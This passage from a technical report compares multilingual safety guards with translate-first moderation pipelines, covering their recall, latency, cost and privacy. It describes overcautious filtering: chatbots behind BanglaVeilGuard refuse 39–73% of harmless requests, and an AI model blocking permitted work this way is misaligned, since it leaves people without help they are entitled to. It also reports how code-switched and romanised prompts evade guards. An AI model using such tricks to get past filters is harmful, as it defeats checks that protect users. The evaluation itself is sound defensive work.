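Romanisation can sometimes help a model. Gupta and colleagues explain that language models often break words in non-Latin scripts into meaningless fragments because their vocabularies are centred on English. Romanising such words can produce pieces that the model has learned. But people spell romanised words in many ways, which makes them harder to process. Whether romanisation helps a model probably depends on how much romanised text was in its training data.

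### Guards on code-switched prompts

Kumar and colleagues tested PolyGuard and other filters on two sets of code-switched prompts. In the first, CSRT, a language model had combined translations of each harmful prompt into text mixing up to ten languages. The second was a mixed version of the Aegis prompts, taken from the 2024 guardrail benchmark. The table gives the filters' F1 scores.

| Filter | CSRT, English | CSRT, mixed | Aegis, English | Aegis, translated | Aegis, mixed |
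|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B | 94.1 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| PolyGuard 0.5B | 94.4 | 84.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.7 | 79.8 | 67.4 | 62.2 | 66.9 |
| MD-Judge | 91.2 | 50.0 | 83.0 | 42.5 | 74.1 |
| OpenAI moderation | 82.8 | 74.2 | 73.3 | 63.8 | 68.1 |
| Google moderation | 83.1 | 82.2 | 74.5 | 73.6 | 72.9 |

Llama Guard 3's score hardly changed on CSRT, but it started lower. The 7B PolyGuard still beat it by almost nine points on the mixed prompts. F1 understates the losses. If nearly all the CSRT prompts are unsafe, MD-Judge's scores imply that it caught about 84% of them in English and 33% when the languages were mixed. The 7B PolyGuard would have fallen from about 89% to 79%.

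On the Aegis prompts, every filter in the table except Google's scored higher on mixed text than on text fully translated into another language, probably because the mixed prompts keep some English words. MD-Judge, which is very weak outside English, gained the most, at 32 points. A guard like that may well classify a message that mixes Hindi with English more accurately than one in Hindi alone.

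Few people write in ten languages at once, so a test that mixes two is more realistic. In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) had a language model mix English with one other language at a time in the harmful prompts from MultiJail. They compared their own guard, MrGuard, with five others.

| Guard | Languages of its safety training | F1, English | F1, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | English and four others | 98.2 | 96.7 |
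| GuardReasoner | English | 95.4 | 93.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Not published | 80.7 | 77.1 |
| WildGuard | English | 95.2 | 81.8 |
| DuoGuard | Mostly English | 90.6 | 71.2 |
| Aegis 2.0 | English | 86.7 | 45.6 |

The researchers counted every prompt as unsafe, so these scores reflect recall but not false alarms. They imply that MrGuard caught about 94% of the mixed prompts and Aegis 2.0 about 30%.

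The comparison between MrGuard and Aegis 2.0 is the most informative, because both started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 30,000 English examples. MrGuard's developers added translated examples in Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian, and trained the guard to write a short explanation before its verdict. They credit the explanations for much of its robustness. GuardReasoner's results support this, since it also explains its verdicts and lost only 2.4 points despite no multilingual safety training. But it had about four times as many English examples as Aegis 2.0, which may have helped too.

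The most favourable result for translating first comes from X-Guard. In its developers' test of 100 prompts that each combined several languages, it labelled 83% correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3, a gap too large to be luck. However, they had built X-Guard's router to recognise this format, split the prompt and translate it piece by piece. When someone switches languages every two or three words, the pieces are too short to identify their language reliably or translate them well out of context. The result may therefore not carry over to sentences like the one from Delhi.

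*Going PLACES* (2026), a study of prompts for image generators, used mixed-language prompts written by people. The researchers translated the non-English parts with Google Translate, then ran two filters on the mixed and English versions. For 2.13% of prompts, one filter flagged the English version but passed the mixed one. The percentage is low partly because it is a share of all the prompts, including those the filter would pass in either form. An operator would also need to know how often the filter flagged the mixed version but passed the English one.

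### The same Bangla prompts in three written forms

Guards seem to handle romanised text worse than mixed-language text. For *BanglaShield*, the newest of these evaluations, Kabir and colleagues wrote each of 2,049 test prompts in three forms: Bangla script, Bangla mixed with another language, and romanised Bangla. Meaning and label stayed the same, so differences between the columns should come from the written form. The figures are the percentages of unsafe prompts the guards missed and safe prompts they flagged.

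| Guard | Script: missed | Script: flagged | Mixed: missed | Mixed: flagged | Romanised: missed | Romanised: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B | 32.7 | 2.3 | 35.2 | 2.4 | 60.4 | 5.6 |
| IndicGuard 4B | 30.3 | 10.6 | 32.3 | 9.9 | 62.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 57.3 | 1.0 | 60.1 | 1.0 | 51.8 | 19.8 |

Mixing languages lowered each guard's recall by only two or three points. Romanising the prompts roughly doubled the share that PolyGuard and IndicGuard missed. The two did about equally badly on romanised text, even though only IndicGuard had been trained on Bangla, so training on Bangla in its own script helped little.

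Llama Guard 3 appears to improve on romanised text, but it also flagged almost 20% of safe prompts, up from 1%. In 1,000 messages, 30 of them unsafe, it would catch about 14 unsafe messages and wrongly flag 192 safe ones. PolyGuard caught fewer unsafe prompts and also raised more false alarms. An operator can't fix that by moving a threshold, because the guard has become worse at distinguishing safe prompts from unsafe ones.

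The miss rates are probably higher than a typical service would see. Nearly a quarter of the "unsafe" prompts are insults or provocations that ask for no harmful help, and Kabir and colleagues think a chatbot should normally answer those. But detection drops just as clearly for the most dangerous requests when they are romanised. PolyGuard caught 84% of them in Bangla script and 56% in romanised form, while IndicGuard's rate fell from 84% to 49%.

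Software produced both the mixed and the romanised versions, and nobody checked them by hand. In the mixed prompts, about 40% of the words were swapped for translations without regard to grammar, so the prompts may read quite unlike real mixed Bangla. The romanised prompts come from a single model, and real users probably spell less consistently than it does.

Romanisation does not always make a model miss many more unsafe prompts, though. Kabir and colleagues also asked six general chat models to classify the prompts. On average, the models labelled 47% of the unsafe prompts as safe when they were in Bangla script and 63% when they were romanised. Gemma 4 31B's rate rose only from 47% to 49%, while Command A+'s rose from 49% to 88%. Gemma still missed about half of the unsafe prompts in either script, so its consistency is of limited use to an operator.

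### Training on romanised examples

The obvious remedy is to train the guard on romanised text, and Kabir and colleagues tested how much this helps. They started from MuRIL, a 237-million-parameter encoder for Indian languages, and trained one version on each of the three written forms and one on all three together. The table gives macro F1 over four labels, from safe to severe.

| Trained on | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on mixed text | Tested on romanised text |
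|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Mixed text | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanised text | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

Training transferred fairly well between Bangla script and mixed text, but hardly at all between either of them and romanised text. MuRIL's developers had trained it on pairs of native-script and romanised sentences before any safety training. That evidently wasn't enough, and the guard also needed labelled safety examples in romanised text.

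Such examples are easy to make. Kabir and colleagues produced theirs by converting existing prompts automatically, and any developer of a native guard could do the same for many languages. Adding the examples did not reduce performance on Bangla script.

The finished guard missed at most 1% of unsafe prompts in any form, but this figure overstates how well it works. The test prompts come from the same six sources as the training data, and the same software romanised both. More than four fifths of the safe test prompts are customer complaints that the researchers built from templates, and these are easy to tell apart from requests for weapons.

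Hassan and Hossain (2026), in *BanglaVeilGuard*, tried a different remedy, partway between the two designs. Their guard keeps the original message and adds notes, such as the Bangla for common romanised words and standard spellings of misspelled ones. Its classifier is a simple statistical model based on words and short sequences of letters. They trained it on 1,664 prompts and tested it on 354 prompts in six forms of Bangla, including dialect and misspelled text.

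| Guard | Unsafe prompts caught (%) | Safe prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BanglaVeilGuard | 88.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 55.2 | 13.3 |
| NVIDIA guard, 8B | 41.7 | 35.6 |

BanglaVeilGuard caught far more harmful prompts than the larger guards, but its test prompts closely resemble its training data. It also blocks messages when its classification is uncertain. Chatbots protected by it refused 39% to 44% of harmless requests overall and 61% to 73% of those in regional dialects, which would make such a service nearly unusable for people who write in them.

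### Would translating romanised text help?

None of the Bangla tests put a translator in front of a guard, but the recall formula can be used to estimate how good the translator would have to be. Suppose an English guard catches 80% of unsafe messages whose harm survives translation and 5% of the rest. PolyGuard caught 39.6% of the unsafe romanised prompts, so a translate-first pipeline would catch more if the translator preserved the harm in more than about 46% of them. For prompts in Bangla script, where PolyGuard caught 67.3%, the translator would have to preserve it in more than about 83%. A translator could therefore lose the harm in more of the romanised prompts and still beat PolyGuard, although romanised text is also harder to translate.

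A service could also convert romanised messages back into the original script and then run its native guard. At best, that would raise PolyGuard's recall by almost 28 points, back to 67.3%. The conversion has to resolve the same ambiguous spellings as translation, but it doesn't have to find English equivalents for slang.

The Urdu results in *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* seem to contradict the Bangla ones, since translation changed the fewest classifier labels for posts in Latin letters. The researchers suggest this is because such posts share more words and word pieces with English. But a label that stays the same after translation can still be wrong. The study also used only one dataset of romanised Urdu and one of Urdu mixed with English, and the mixed one was labelled for emotion rather than harm.

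### LionGuard 2, a small classifier for Singapore

Singlish, spoken in Singapore, is a form of English that draws on Chinese, Malay and Tamil and has its own slang and abbreviations. Guards trained mainly on standard English tend to miss harm in such language, a weakness that *Lost in Localization* (2025) calls a "localization blind spot". The paper introduced RabakBench, a Singlish safety test set with human-checked versions in Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

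*LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that GovTech, a Singapore government agency, built with a university partner for this kind of text. The government uses it on an internal platform to check prompts and chatbot responses. The filter is a very small native guard, meaning that it classifies the text in its original language.

LionGuard 2 uses an OpenAI embedding model to turn each message into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, then passes them to a classifier with 0.85 million parameters. GovTech leaves the embedding model unchanged and trains only the classifier, and the training takes less than two minutes. The classifier gives one overall verdict and separate scores for six categories: hate, sexual content, self-harm, insults, violence and misconduct. For some categories it also estimates severity, and the probability of the more serious level can never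 exceed that of the milder one.

The classifier's performance depends heavily on the embedding model. When the team retrained the classifier with five other models, the best of them scored 64.2 on RabakBench's Singlish, compared with 88.1 for OpenAI's. But if OpenAI changes or withdraws its model, GovTech may have to retrain and retest the classifier.

The training set contains 26,207 texts, compared with 1.91 million in PolyGuard's. About 20,300 are comments from Singaporean forums, about 2,100 are local comments that a language model rewrote as chatbot requests, and the rest come from public English datasets. Three language models labelled every text, and the team kept only the texts on which all three agreed. It had chosen these models from six candidates because their labels best matched those of six human annotators. Chinese, Malay and Tamil appear only where Singaporeans had mixed them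 into Singlish.

Tan and colleagues compared LionGuard 2 with filters from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and with Llama Guard 3 and 4. The table gives LionGuard 2's F1 on three Singaporean test sets, followed by the best score among the other six systems.

| Text | RabakBench | SGHateCheck | Third local set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish | 88.1, 69.6 | 98.8, 89.6 | 99.7, 94.7 |
| Malay | 87.8, 69.7 | 92.1, 79.1 | 98.2, 90.8 |
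| Chinese | 78.4, 74.0 | 97.4, 89.3 | 99.2, 92.0 |
| Tamil | 66.6, 73.4 | 64.5, 75.3 | 71.5, 87.6 |

LionGuard 2 led in Singlish, Malay and Chinese on all three sets, by 4 to 19 points, and trailed in Tamil on all three. (Another table in the paper swaps its Malay and Chinese scores on RabakBench. It would still lead in both languages, by about 9 points in Malay and 14 in Chinese.)

LionGuard 2's widest margins are on RabakBench, which probably favours it because members of the same team built that test set and it uses the same harm categories as LionGuard 2's training data. On a set of 391 new cases from native speakers, its lead over its nearest competitor was smaller, at 8.3 points in Malay and 2.4 in Chinese. In general English tests, LionGuard 2 had the best score on two sets that contain only unsafe prompts, but trailed Llama Guard 3 by almost 12 points on OpenAI's Moderation set.

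Messy typing had little effect on LionGuard 2. Adding random misspellings, punctuation and capital letters to the Singlish part of RabakBench lowered LionGuard 2's F1 by 1.5 points, compared with almost 12 points for OpenAI's filter.

Local data seems to explain more of this success than the small design does. The classifier's average F1 was 80.3 when trained only on Singaporean comments, 45.3 when trained only on public English data, and 81.5 when trained on both. In an early experiment, the team also fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on Singlish text, which raised its score on RabakBench's Singlish from 55.2 to 89.8, four points above the small classifier trained for comparison. A larger guard can therefore learn Singlish just as well, but training it took 16 hours on a specialised chip.

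Training on machine translations, by contrast, made the filter worse. Trained only on Singlish, it scored 50.9 on RabakBench's Tamil, and adding Malay and Tamil translations of the same comments cut this to 23.1. *CultureGuard* had gained more than 17 points from translated examples, but those were translated from standard English rather than Singlish abuse. After reading some of the translations, Tan and colleagues suspected that the language model's output had either lost the toxicity or got the context wrong. A translate-first pipeline would have to translate this kind of comment whenever a user wrote one.

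## Speed, cost and using both designs together

Besides changing what some messages mean, translation makes users wait. A language model reads a whole message in one parallel pass but writes one token at a time because each new token depends on those before it. A classifier that returns a score needs only the reading pass, while a translator must also write out the whole message in English.

Suppose that a message has 200 tokens, that its English translation is equally long, and that the translator writes 100 tokens a second. The delay is

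Added delay = tokens in the translation ÷ tokens written per second = 200 ÷ 100 = 2 seconds

The English guard then adds its own time. Many guards also generate their verdicts as text, but these are short. At the same speed, a 14-token verdict takes 0.14 seconds.

### How much faster translation can get

A smaller translator generates text faster. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a proposed chip for running language models, reports that a guard with 4 billion parameters takes 39.0 milliseconds to generate a 14-token verdict on an NVIDIA B300, a current data-centre chip. At that rate, about 2.8 milliseconds per token, a translator of the same size would need about 560 milliseconds to generate 200 tokens. A 1.7-billion-parameter model generates the verdict in 26.8 milliseconds, so a translator of that size would need about 380 milliseconds for the same translation.

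Smaller models usually make more mistakes, though. The smaller of the paper's two guards wrongly flagged 20.0% of the prompts in a harmless test set, compared with 9.8% for the larger one. The proposed chip would write the larger guard's verdict in one millisecond. At that rate, a 200-token translation would take about 14 milliseconds. If operators ever get such hardware, delay will be only a minor drawback of translating.

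A service can also split a message into sentences and translate them in parallel. Eight 25-token sentences would take about 70 milliseconds on the B300 instead of 560, if the chip had spare capacity. But the translator would process the third sentence, for example, without the earlier text that shows what "it" refers to. Batching messages from different users lets one chip serve more people, which lowers the cost, but it doesn't speed up any single message.

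Caching, or storing earlier translations for reuse, helps most in long conversations. If a service checks the whole conversation after every turn and each turn has 200 tokens, it translates 11,000 tokens over ten turns without a cache and 2,000 with one.

### Measured delays

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, timed current guards on the same 450 English prompts in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (June 2026). It produced the benchmark in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own guards were included. The guards ran on B200-class chips and handled one prompt at a time, except for OpenAI's moderation model. Only OpenAI hosts that model, so its delay isn't directly comparable. The benchmark included no translators, so it can't show which design is faster.

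Zhao and colleagues timed 12 guards, including two versions of their own BabelGuard, on an older A100 chip, and averaged the results over their own multilingual test and six others.

| Guard | Milliseconds per message |
|---|---|
| DuoGuard 1.5B | 21 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 53 |
| BabelGuard 1.5B | 55 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 111 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 225 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 279 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 318 |
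| Qwen3Guard 8B | 330 |
| Nemotron 8B | 400 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 773 |
| BabelGuard 7B | 1,460 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 13,263 |

A guard's speed seems to depend more on how much it writes than on its size. The smallest Qwen3Guard took twice as long as the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, probably because it writes a verdict and harm category while Llama Guard writes little more than "safe" or "unsafe". gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning first and took 13 seconds. An operator that used it on the original text would probably wait longer than one that translated each message and ran a fast English guard.

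These times are high for a live service because the researchers used a general-purpose software library. Singh and colleagues measured 33 milliseconds for Nemotron 3.5 on text with a custom policy, using faster serving software and a newer H100 chip. They measured this without the model's optional written reasoning, which takes longer.

Text in some scripts splits into many more tokens than English, which also slows a native guard. The effect is probably small for short messages, because the guard processes all the tokens in parallel. DuoGuard's average time stayed between 20 and 23 milliseconds on every test set. Translating first doesn't avoid the extra tokens, because the translator has to process them too.

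A translate-first pipeline can offset some of the translation delay by using a fast English guard. Newhauser and Zaratiana's *GLiGuard* describes a 300-million-parameter classifier, trained on English safety data, that produces all its labels in one pass. By their own measurements, it took 26 milliseconds on a 64-token text, while a much larger guard that generates its verdict as text took 426.

Hosted translators are slower than most of these guards. According to Microsoft's *service limits*, Azure Translator typically returns texts of up to 100 characters (only about 25 tokens of English) in 150 to 300 milliseconds, and can take up to 15 seconds. Language IO's *API rate limits and load testing* reports an average of 700 milliseconds for its translation service, with one request in a hundred taking more than 1,125 milliseconds. Detecting the language adds another 167 milliseconds on average.

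Nobody appears to have timed both designs on the same hardware. A rough estimate from the B300 figures is that a 200-token message would take a native guard about 40 milliseconds and a translate-first pipeline about 600, if every model has 4 billion parameters.

A service can hide part of that delay because, as Artificial Analysis notes, a check on the user's prompt can run alongside the chat model. The service sends the original prompt to the chat model immediately and holds back the answer until the filter clears the prompt, so the user waits only for the slower of the two. When the filter blocks a prompt, the chat model's work is wasted, but few messages are blocked.

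### Stopping an answer partway through

The delay from checking the chat model's answers is harder to hide, because users expect to see the text as the model writes it. A streaming guard scores the answer while the model is still writing and can stop it midway.

Translation fits badly with this. The German sentence "Ich werde dich morgen nach der Arbeit anrufen" means "I will call you tomorrow after work". Changing the last word to "umbringen" makes it "I will kill you tomorrow after work". English needs the main verb near the start, so the translator has to wait for the final German word. A native guard also needs that word to detect the threat, but it can react as soon as the word appears, without waiting for a translation.

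Suppose the chat model writes 50 tokens a second in sentences of 25 tokens, and the translator writes 100 tokens a second. Each sentence takes half a second to write and a quarter of a second to translate. By the time the translation is finished, the chat model has written 12 more tokens. The service must either hold back every sentence until its check is complete or let the user see up to 37 unchecked tokens.

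The Stream version of Qwen3Guard scores every token as it arrives. PGuard, the classifier built into the chat model, updates its record of the answer at every token but, in the default setting of its tests, gives a score only at every tenth token. The next score therefore comes at most nine tokens after any given token, or 0.18 seconds later at 50 tokens a second.

*PGuard* reports that, of the unsafe answers the system caught, 86.3% were flagged within the first tenth of their length and 92.3% within the first fifth. These figures may reflect the user's question as much as the answer, since PGuard reads both. HaloGuard 2.0 initially had the same problem.

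The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a better way to measure delay. Annotators took 813 ordinary answers and 569 that included the model's reasoning, and marked the sentence where each first became unsafe or controversial. Researchers can then tell a quick detection from an alarm that came before any harm appeared.

False alarms are more disruptive here because the user sees an answer break off. PGuard's versions flagged 4.4% to 5.4% of harmless answers from real conversations, while Qwen3Guard Stream flagged 1.9%. PGuard's best F1 on the multilingual answers in PolyGuardPrompts was also slightly lower, at 0.766, against 0.770 for Qwen3Guard Stream and 0.781 for the ordinary version.

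### Compute, upkeep and privacy

A language model uses roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A 4-billion-parameter guard model uses about 1.6 trillion operations to read a 200-token message in its original language. A translator of the same size uses about 3.2 trillion to read the message and write a 200-token translation, and an English guard uses another 1.6 trillion to read that translation. Translating first therefore takes about three times as much computation per message. English messages skip the translator, so if they make up 61.8% of traffic, as in the ShareChat collection, translating first takes about 1.8 times as much computation on average.

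In tests by PGuard's developers, running a separate large model as a guard raised the cost of serving to as much as 2.7 times that of the chat model alone, while PGuard raised it by 3.6%. The difference would be smaller for a service whose chat model is much larger than its guard.

Hosted translators also limit how much text a customer can send. A service with a million non-English messages a day, each 800 characters long, would send about 33 million characters an hour on average. Azure's standard paid tier allows 40 million an hour, which the service could exceed on a busy evening. Azure's custom models, which an operator might want to train on harmful text, accept only 3,600 characters a second, or four or five of these messages. The service would reach Language IO's monthly cap of 200,000 requests in less than five hours.

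Easier upkeep has been one of the better arguments for translating, since a new rule requires changing only one English guard. The advantage shrinks when a native guard accepts rules as text. Zhao and colleagues left a tenth of the safety rules out of BabelGuard's training, then tested it on messages that involved those rules. Supplying the missing rule with each message raised average F1 from 0.61 to 0.75. But the guard still caught only 42% of the responses that broke an unfamiliar rule, so important new rules probably need new training examples too.

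Retraining seems manageable. After a second round of training with additional rules, BabelGuard did about equally well on the old and new rules. Producing training examples in many languages can also be largely automated. The pipeline in *HaloGuard 1.0* stores instructions on script, formality and loanwords for each of its 46 languages, and sends each group of languages to a suitable translation model. Translating first needs upkeep too, because the system has to be retested each time the translator changes.

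Sending users' messages to an outside translator gives another company access to them, and people tell chatbots about their health, families and crimes. Microsoft says that it doesn't write text submitted to Translator to persistent storage and keeps no record of it in its data centres. According to Microsoft's *Azure Translator Text translation*, customers can choose between a conventional translator and several large language models for each request, and the choice affects the location of data, among other things. Operators should check that the storage terms cover the model they select.

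An operator can avoid exposing messages to an outside translation company by running an open translator itself. A hosted native-language filter raises the same privacy concern, so the advantage comes from running the software on the operator's own machines. But an operator that rents its translator from one company and its filter from another exposes each message to both.

### Sending each language to the better design

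An operator could test both designs on each language and send messages in that language to whichever does better.

Published results are a poor guide to that choice. *Translate, then Detect* tested old toxicity classifiers, so its results, which favour translating Ukrainian and classifying Arabic directly, may not hold for current guards, which did badly on difficult Arabic cases. Results for one guard may also not apply to another. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated requests to AI agents, error rates changed significantly in 39 of 77 combinations of guard and language. Attacks became harder for a 9-billion-parameter Nemotron to detect in all five languages, while TS-Guard, which has 7.6 billion parameters, caught slightly more attacks in some languages and fewer in others.

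A difference between the two designs' scores can also be due to chance. With 200 unsafe messages and a true recall of 80% for both designs, the typical random error in each score is 2.8 percentage points. By the formula given earlier for gaps between languages, with d = 1.13 for two scores, these equally good designs would differ by about 3 points on average. The gap would be smaller if they tended to miss the same messages. Since translating is slower and costs more, a sensible rule is to use the native guard unless translation's recall is clearly more than 3 points higher.

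Routing also inherits the language detector's mistakes, such as taking romanised Hindi for English.

### Translating only the uncertain messages

A cheaper combination is to run the native guard on every message and translate only those whose classification is uncertain. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label can identify these messages. The difference between its strict and loose settings on PolyGuardPrompts suggests that the label covers about 12% of unsafe prompts and 6% of safe ones.

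At those rates, the service would translate about 62 of every 1,000 messages if 30 of the 1,000 were unsafe. If the native check takes 40 milliseconds and the translated check adds 600, the average delay is about 77 milliseconds, but each translated message is delayed by 640. If the English guard judged all 62 correctly, the service would have the strict setting's 87% recall and the loose setting's 3% false-positive rate, but a real guard would do worse.

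This design can't recover the 13% of unsafe prompts that Qwen3Guard confidently labelled safe. That matters most in languages the guard handles poorly, where it may confidently give a threat a low score. An operator could lower the score that triggers translation in those languages, or translate every message in them.

*PGuard* tested a related design, which sends only the answers that PGuard flags to a slower external guard that reasons before deciding. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the average score rose from 95.16 to 96.72. All of the gain came from fewer false alarms, because the second guard checks only flagged answers and cannot catch what PGuard misses. On harmless traffic, PGuard flagged 0.215% of answers, so the second guard rarely had to run, and it cut the share blocked to 0.056%.

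An operator could use a translator and an English guard in that second position. This would help if the original-language guard flags too much in some language, but not if it misses too much.

### Flagging when either filter flags

To catch more harm, a service can run both designs on every message and block it if either one flags it. Suppose that the native guard has a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and that the translate-first pipeline has 0.75 and 0.08. If their errors are independent, an unsafe message gets through only when both miss it, and a safe message only when both pass it:

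Recall = 1 − (0.20 × 0.25) = 0.95

False-positive rate = 1 − (0.95 × 0.92) = 0.126

Most messages are safe, so false alarms add up even when a filter's recall is 0.95. The table shows hypothetical results for 10,000 messages, 1% of them unsafe. The correlated rows assume that the two filters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means independent.

| Rule | Unsafe caught (of 100) | Safe flagged (of 9,900) | Precision |
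|---|---|---|---|
| Native guard alone | 80 | 495 | 13.9% |
| Translate-first alone | 75 | 792 | 8.7% |
| Either flags, independent errors | 95 | 1,247 | 7.1% |
| Either flags, correlated errors | 86 | 955 | 8.3% |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Both must flag, correlated errors | 69 | 332 | 17% |

If the two designs make independent errors, adding the translate-first pipeline to the native guard catches 15 more unsafe messages but also flags 752 more safe ones, or about 50 false alarms for each extra catch. Precision falls from 13.9% to 7.1%, so 13 out of every 14 flagged messages are harmless.

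Changing one guard's threshold might work as well as using two filters. On PolyGuardPrompts, Qwen3Guard's strict setting raised recall by 12 points and false positives by about 6. The two filters in this example raise them by 15 and 7.6, nearly the same ratio, but require a translator and a second guard. Before adding another filter, an operator should check whether it works better than lowering the existing filter's threshold.

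Independent errors are also unlikely. The share of unsafe messages that both filters miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With miss rates of 0.20 and 0.25 and a correlation of 0.5, both filters miss 13.7% of unsafe messages instead of 5%, and combined recall is 0.86. The translate-first pipeline then adds only six catches per 10,000 messages, at a cost of about 73 false alarms each.

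Both filters tend to miss a request that hides its purpose behind an innocent story, because translation preserves the story. Many guards were also trained on the same English data, with the same gaps and labelling errors. If an operator uses one multilingual guard for both routes, the two are likely to make many of the same errors. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's tests, changing the language of the request changed at most 12.1% of any guard's verdicts. Two different guards trained on different data should share fewer errors.

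An AI-written summary on NVIDIA's developer site reports a more encouraging result for stacking filters. The first layer raised detection of policy violations from 75% to 83%, and further layers raised it towards 99%. But those layers covered harmful content, off-topic requests and jailbreaks, so each could catch violations that the others weren't designed to detect. Adding a second filter that checks the same message for the same harm improves detection less.

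With the either-flags rule, the service also loses the native guard's speed. It can block a message as soon as one filter flags it, but it must wait for both to finish before passing one, so nearly every user waits for the translator.

An operator can estimate how much the two filters' misses overlap before paying to deploy both, by running them on the same 200 unsafe messages in a language and counting how many get past both. With the miss rates in this example, about 10 would get through if the filters' errors were independent, and about 27 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5.
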